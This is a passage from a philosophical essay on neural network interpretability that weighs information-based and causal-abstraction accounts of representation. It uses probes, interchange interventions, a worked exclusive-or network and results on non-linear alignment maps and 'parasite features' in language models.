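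*Refit the Probe* (2026) warns in its subtitle that removing a single direction doesn't test whether a network needs a property. If a new probe can still detect the property after the removal, the network may be able to detect it too. The paper studies small networks trained on formal tasks such as keeping track of nested brackets and deciding whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. Its probes scored between 99.97% and 100% on these two tasks, while control probes did no better than guessing from the position in the sequence. Careful controls can thus establish that the information is present, but removing one direction still doesn't test whether the network needs it.

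### When does use amount to representation?

Yetman uses experiments like these to argue that some language models really do have representations. He proposes that an internal state represents a feature if four conditions hold:

- **Information.** The state carries information about the feature.
- **Exploitability.** The system can make use of that information.
- **Behaviour.** Using it enables the system to behave robustly in ways that relate to the feature, meaning that small changes in the conditions don't disrupt the behaviour.
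- **Role.** The state plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

He says the conditions are jointly sufficient but leaves open whether they are all necessary. Probes provide evidence for the first two conditions, and interventions provide evidence for the others. On this account, Othello-GPT represents the board.

Yetman ties representation to robust behaviour rather than to success. Someone who holds a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but it is still a map. This seems right, and it fits the classifier that is nearly always wrong when the correlation between blur and eagles reverses.

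Yetman's conditions do much less to answer Ramsey's complaint that "representation" has come to mean anything causally relevant to processing. Yetman quotes the complaint and wants a more demanding notion, but he also says that information isn't a substance and plays no causal role itself. On his view, a system exploits information when its behaviour can depend on a state in a way that suits the state's content. A critic can accept all of this for Othello-GPT and describe it as causal mediation, in which the moves affect the directions and the directions affect the predictions.

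A gun's firing pin is a problem for Yetman's conditions too, because it seems to meet all four in any gun that fires reliably. Yetman could say that the gun's behaviour isn't robust enough, but he admits that robustness has no sharp, universal threshold and depends partly on the task and the environment. His conditions also don't include function, so they don't answer the objection that hidden units have the function of passing causes along.

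The experiments can't settle that objection either. When Nanda and colleagues edited the activations for a square, the activations affected the predictions even though they no longer matched the real board. Similarly, Dretske's Buster would flee if an electrode produced his internal state with no O present. A defender of information would call this a misrepresentation that the experimenters induced, but that assumes the activations are supposed to match the board, which the edit doesn't show.

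The edits would have had the same effects in a network with identical weights that came together by chance, so they can't show that the directions have the selected function of carrying information about the board. The edits do support giving the directions a contribution function, because the directions' ability to track the board can help explain how the model predicts legal moves. Ramsey and his critics disagree about whether that makes the directions informers or only mediators.

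Evidence about selected function would have to come from training. Researchers could train the same model on games in which players put discs on random empty squares, whether or not the moves were legal. Knowing who owns each square would then not help the model predict the next move. If the directions for "mine" and "yours" failed to form, or formed but had no effect on the predictions, that would suggest that ordinary training forms these directions and connects them to the predictions because they carry information about the board.

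## Can causal abstraction say what a unit represents without an appeal to information?

When Nanda and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's activations for a square, the model's predictions changed as the rules of the game required. *Causal abstraction* defines this kind of match precisely, as a relation between two causal models in which the simpler one correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the more detailed one. Some philosophers think a hidden unit can get its content from this relation. If so, we could state in purely causal terms what the unit represents, and not just that the network depends on it.

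### Swapping activations between runs

A causal model consists of variables and rules for computing some of them from others. The exclusive-or network is one. A simpler model of the same task has two inputs, an output, and a variable B, which is true when both inputs are on. The output is on if at least one input is on and B is false.

The fact that h2 comes on when both inputs do is not enough to show that h2 implements B. The standard test is an *interchange intervention*. As *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines it, the experimenter runs the network on a *base* input but gives the chosen unit the activation it would have had on a *source* input.

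On the base input (0,1), unit h1 is on, h2 is off, and the output is 1. On the source input (1,1), h2 is on. If we put that activation into the base run, h2 cancels the effect of h1 and the output becomes 0. The simple model predicts this because we have made B true, even though at least one input is still on.

Four base inputs and four source inputs allow sixteen swaps. *Interchange intervention accuracy*, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines it, is the proportion that turn out as the simple model predicts. We can match B with each hidden unit in turn:

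| Unit matched with B | Swaps that turn out as predicted | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| h1 | 6 of 16 | 38% |
| h2 | 16 of 16 | 100% |
| h3 | 11 of 16 | 69% |

The simple model is therefore an exact abstraction of the network if B corresponds to h2. Swapping h3 never changes the output, so the result matches the simple model in the eleven cases where that model predicts no change. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats scores below 100% as degrees of approximate abstraction. By that standard h3 does fairly well despite having no effect on the output, so a score means little until we know what an irrelevant unit would get.

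In trained networks, an abstract variable may correspond to a direction in activation space rather than to a unit. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) looks for such directions with *distributed alignment search*, which learns a rotation of the space. The rotation is adjusted until swapping values along the chosen new axes has the effects that the simple model predicts. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies this approach to Alpaca, a language model. The function that turns activations into values on the new axes is called an *alignment map*. Researchers also have to specify which axes go with which variable, because two models can match on the effects of every intervention without this showing where the detailed one represents each variable (*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, 2026).

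### Inheriting content from an abstract variable

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that a vehicle can inherit its content from the abstract variable it implements. In their example, a child sees two shapes and two faces and has to say whether the relation between the shapes (same or different) also holds between the faces. A simple model of this task has one variable for whether the shapes match, another for whether the faces have the same expression, and an output that is "yes" when the two variables have the same value.

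Geiger and colleagues also describe a small neural network that implements this model. Two of its hidden units compare the faces. If a smile is coded as 1 and a frown as 0, one unit is active when only the first face is smiling, and the other when only the second is. The two units have equal activations exactly when the expressions match. They play the role of the "same expression" variable only as a pair, so Geiger and colleagues say that the pair represents sameness of facial expression.

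By the same reasoning, h2 represents that both inputs are on. We can reach this conclusion without measuring information, and it doesn't depend on how often each input occurs. If the second input were always off, h2 would carry no information, but swapping in h2's activation from (1,1) would have the same effect as before.

The argument holds only if the network's inputs and outputs already have content. Geiger and colleagues assume that they do and set aside where that content comes from. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) similarly assumes that the high-level model comes with a complete interpretation.

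Changing the sensors shows how much depends on this proviso. Suppose each input of the exclusive-or network is on when a certain door is open, and we then replace the sensors with ones that are on when the door is closed.

| Sensors | h1 is on when | h2 is on when | Output is on when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On for open doors | at least one door is open | both doors are open | exactly one door is open |
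| On for closed doors | at least one door is closed | both doors are closed | exactly one door is open |

With two doors, exactly one is open if and only if exactly one is closed, so the output means the same thing in both cases. The weights and the results of all sixteen swaps are also the same. But h2 now represents the opposite state of the doors. Its place in the simple model determines what it represents only after we have decided what the inputs represent.

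The obvious way to decide what an input stands for is by what it covaries with, which brings information about the world back in. But an input can also get its meaning in other ways. The words that a language model receives have meanings because of how people use them, and someone could stipulate that an input stands for a door. If an electrician mistakenly connects that input to a smoke detector, though, the stipulation won't help explain when the lamp comes on. So the proviso requires some source of content outside the network, and if we want to explain success in the world, that source must include covariation or something that guarantees it.

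A critic could reply by adding the doors to the causal model, which would make the link between doors and inputs one more causal relation. But the model could also include the magnets in the door sensors or the people who open the doors, so the difficulty of picking one cause out of many returns.

The proviso helps Geiger and colleagues answer Ramsey's example of the firing pin. A model with variables for the trigger, the pin and the shot would fit a gun perfectly. But the pin can't inherit content from its place in that model, because neither the trigger's movement nor the shot means anything. When a network's inputs and outputs have meanings, its hidden units look more like the intermediate symbols in an adding machine, which Ramsey accepts as representations. This seems a better answer to his challenge than saying that hidden units respond reliably to things, although it applies only to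 networks whose inputs and outputs already represent something.

### Information, use and the possibility of error

Geiger and colleagues check their proposal against three criteria from Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. In one of her examples, BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. To assess this explanation, we have to know what it would be for BERT's activations to represent parts of speech. She proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

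- **Information.** The pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** It is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property for some input.

She regards these as building blocks for a theory of representation, and not as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions.

An exact abstraction meets the information criterion for conditions on the network's inputs. Unit h2 is on exactly when both inputs are on, so it carries full information about that condition whenever the condition varies. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *Parasite Features* that one strict definition of causal abstraction explicitly requires the swapped-in activation to contain enough information to predict the abstract variable's value. Causal abstraction therefore requires covariation with the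 inputs and leaves out only the bit counts and the frequencies they depend on.

The use criterion is harder to test. Harding proposes a test like amnesic probing, except that removing the information must leave the activation otherwise unchanged. The test has to remove the information in the form the later layers decode, but we don't know how they decode it. She therefore uses probes as stand-ins for those layers, limited to probes that could plausibly resemble them, such as linear probes if the layers are linear. The removal has to prevent every successful probe of this kind from decoding the information.

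It is also hard to leave the activation otherwise unchanged, because the same activations can carry information about several properties. Suppose BERT is predicting whether "waves" or "wave" follows "The man with the children". Removing information about which nouns are singular might also damage information about how the words relate grammatically. If BERT then predicted "wave", we wouldn't know which change caused the error.

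An interchange intervention is less disruptive, because it replaces an activation with one that the network produces for another input. It can still create combinations of activations that no input produces. If the base input is (0,0) and the source input is (1,1), swapping h2 gives a run in which h2 is on while h1 is off. But the swaps show that the output depends on h2 as it should if h2 stands for "both inputs are on". Causal abstraction seems to meet the use criterion if using information requires only this kind of dependence, though Ramsey would say it requires more.

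For the misrepresentation criterion, Geiger and colleagues first suppose that both faces are smiling and an experimenter sets the "same expression" variable to "different". The variable then has the wrong value, and the model gives the wrong answer. They also consider an error that no experimenter causes. Suppose the simple model fits a trained network almost perfectly, but one mismatched pair of inputs puts the network in the state that matching pairs normally produce. It is natural to say that the network misrepresents that pair.

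However, a slightly more complicated model could include the exception and fit the network perfectly. Under that model, the network made no error. This is the disjunction problem again, and choosing the most accurate abstraction gives the wrong answer. For the classifier's unit that responds to horses and to cows at night, a variable for "horse or cow at night" would predict the results of swaps better than one for "horse".

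Geiger and colleagues recognise this difficulty and suggest two reasons to prefer the less accurate model. The larger system might treat the exceptional response as an error and tend to correct it, or the less accurate model might be simpler and more useful for prediction. The first reason depends on facts about learning or correction that go beyond the abstraction. The second doesn't, but the simpler model won't always give the unit the content we want. "Dark four-legged outline" is about as simple as "horse or cow", and it could fit some networks better than either model.

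In a later version of her paper, Harding instead counts an activation as incorrect if it leads the later layers, working as usual, to process the input as though it had a property that it lacks. This typically makes performance worse by the task's standard for good and bad outputs. h2 can then be wrong, but someone has to supply the task, as Baker and colleagues do when they assign one to a brain area. *Representation in large language models* objects that tying criteria to a task makes claims about representation less general.

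Anyone who wants to explain a mistake by saying that a unit misrepresented something needs the third criterion. Others could drop it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for its own purposes, since it already requires beliefs to be sufficiently accurate and to affect behaviour. An appeal to information doesn't automatically satisfy the criterion either. On Dretske's strict notion, a state can carry the information that a horse is present only if one is. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) observes that this rules out misrepresentation if representing something just is carrying that information.

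### Any algorithm in almost any network

So far, abstract variables have corresponded to units, groups of units, or directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and without some restriction it becomes far too easy to satisfy. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we allow any invertible alignment map, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

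1. **Countable inputs.** The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
2. **No lost inputs.** Every layer has different activations for different inputs.
3. **Reachable outputs.** In every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
4. **Room for the algorithm.** The network's units can be divided up to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. **Correct answers.** The network performs the task.

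The theorem uses the kind of abstraction that researchers usually test, in which every swapped-in value must come from a run on some input.

The exclusive-or network shows how an unrestricted map can succeed. Consider an algorithm that stores the first input in a variable V and then compares V with the second input. The network doesn't work this way, because it stores the first input only in h3, which the output unit ignores. But the three hidden units have a different pattern for each input, so we can translate each pattern into values of V and another variable, W:

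| Input | h1, h2, h3 | V (first input) | W (second input) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0,0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

To swap V, we translate the base pattern into V and W, replace V with its value from the source, and translate back. For base (0,1) and source (1,1), this changes V from 0 to 1 and leaves W at 1. The table translates these values back into the pattern 1, 1, 1, and the output becomes 0, as the algorithm predicts. All sixteen swaps work, but only because the map changes h2 as well as h3, and in some cases h1 too. The map calculates h1 and h2 for the new combination of inputs, which is the same calculation the first layer performs.

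No linear map can do this. A linear swap changes the weighted sum that reaches the output unit by $s(\text{source}) - s(\text{base})$, where $s$ assigns a fixed number to each input. With base (0,0), the sum starts at 0. Swapping in V from (1,0) must raise it above the threshold of 0.5, but swapping in V from (0,1) must not, so $s(1,0)$ must be greater than $s(0,1)$. With base (0,1), the sum starts at 1, and swapping in V from (1,0) must lower it to 0.5 or less, so $s(1,0)$ must also be less than $s(0,1)$, which contradicts the first result.

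Sutter and colleagues also tested whether researchers could find such maps in practice. They first trained a small network on a task like the child's. The network had to decide whether two pairs of inputs were alike in being matched or mismatched. With linear maps, the accuracy of two algorithms dropped sharply in the third layer, as earlier work had found. With non-linear maps, both algorithms fitted every layer almost perfectly. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even in a network with random weights.

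Their second task used Pythia, a family of language models. The model reads that two people, say Juana and Kristi, found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it has to complete the sentence with "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one variable, for the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps fitted the algorithm to smaller models too. These maps also reached 100% accuracy on models of every size before training, when their weights were still random. For the largest model, a complex map scored nearly 100% throughout training, although the model began to answer correctly only after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance more closely.

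A randomly initialised language model is unlikely to implement an algorithm for working out who got the mango, so the map must be supplying much of the computation. Sutter and colleagues compare this problem to the worry about powerful probes. Just as a powerful enough probe can read almost any property from a layer that keeps its inputs distinct, a powerful enough map can use such a layer to imitate any algorithm.

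### Explaining new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it with arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on loose definitions, physical systems implement computations far too easily. They are still inclined to say that a network implements an algorithm even when the map is contrived, because someone with the map could control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. We usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in cases we haven't observed.

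If the child compares the two faces and then compares the two relations, and she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, her internal state didn't represent sameness in general. A contrived map gives no reason to expect success with arrows. According to Geiger and colleagues, work by Huang and others found that locating causal variables with linear maps helps predict how language models handle variants of a task, such as a question about prices that switches to Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

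The experiments with Pythia give this reply some support. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues also say that the maps were strikingly hard to find, and that reversible neural networks couldn't learn them. This is true of one algorithm, for which accuracy stayed at about 50%, but the same kind of network learned nearly perfect maps for several others. Testing on new cases is therefore a better safeguard than hoping that contrived maps will be too hard to learn.

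Geiger and colleagues conclude that representations "understood purely through their causal role" are not enough to explain unobserved behaviour. We also need to understand how the system learns and how it fits new inputs into an existing procedure. This is a substantial concession from defenders of a causal account, but it doesn't commit them to Shannon information. To predict that the child will succeed with arrows, we have to expect the state that covaried with matching faces to covary with matching arrows. A critic can describe this covariation as a fact about what will cause the state, and for a network's own inputs that description is complete.

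### Linear maps can mislead too

Sutter and colleagues show in *Parasite Features* that restricting researchers to linear maps doesn't solve the problem, even though linear maps couldn't find the variable V in the exclusive-or network. They imagine adding to a language model a neuron whose value is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. Like h3, the neuron has no outgoing weights. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

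Suppose that this direction is at −0.5 for singular subjects and that the model produces a plural verb when it is above zero. The base sentence is about a man and the source sentence is about a woman. If we swap values along a line halfway between the gender neuron and the number direction, the difference of 2 in gender moves both by 1:

$$(-1,\,-0.5) \;\rightarrow\; (0,\,0.5)$$

The second number is now positive, so the model writes "the man are". It looks as though the model uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are", although the gender neuron affects nothing. Sutter and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*, which joins a direction that carries information to an unrelated direction that has an effect.

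They found such a feature in a real language model, Pythia-1B, without adding a neuron. A rotation followed by a linear map on just two dimensions let them use the subject's gender to control the number of the verb. Nobody would think the model works this way, so this example is harmless. Their second example is more troubling because it concerns a plausible hypothesis, that Llama 3.1 8B has a variable for whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers. If so, in the sum 27 + 64, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible maps found what looked like it.

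Sutter and colleagues found that, within those two dimensions, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without, while a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by ten. After they removed both dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of the sums right, compared with 99.1% normally and an average of 99.12% after removing two random dimensions. The feature may make a small contribution, and other parts of the model may have compensated for its removal. But if the model relied on this feature to carry ones, removing it should have reduced accuracy far more.

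Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that a successful swap can be an illusion if it combines a direction that has no effect with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that using a direction with no effect of its own doesn't automatically make an explanation unfaithful. Sutter and colleagues instead object to combining two causally independent directions, though they admit that causal independence is hard to define for a neural network. One sign they suggest is that the two features are conceptually unrelated, as gender and number are. We can check for that sign only if we already have some idea of what the directions represent.

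### Limits on the map and limits on use

One reason to prefer linear maps is that the next layer begins by computing weighted sums, so it can easily use whatever a weighted sum makes available. Geiger and colleagues say that this partly motivates linear maps, and Harding restricts her probes for the same reason. A limit on the map therefore has the same role as the choice of decoders in the measure of usable information. It allows only variables in a form that later layers could use.

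This suggests that causal abstraction needs an idea from information-theoretic accounts to avoid triviality, but a critic can state the restriction in causal terms, as a requirement that the map do no more computation than the part of the network that comes next. In the exclusive-or network, this requirement excludes the map that recalculates h1 and h2. Calling the restriction a limit on usable information makes its purpose clearer but doesn't add a new fact about the network.

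Neither version of the restriction excludes parasite features. The imaginary gender neuron is in a form that the next layer could easily read, but the next layer has no connection to it. A linear map finds information that later layers *could* use, and the swap produces its effect by changing the activations along a different direction. So researchers still have to remove the informative direction by itself, as in amnesic probing.

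The restriction can also be too strict. The many non-linear layers that follow a given layer in a deep network may together use information that no weighted sum could extract. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that Csordás and others trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks used a vector's direction to store which symbol occurred and its size to store the symbol's position in the sequence. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would miss a variable on which those networks depended.
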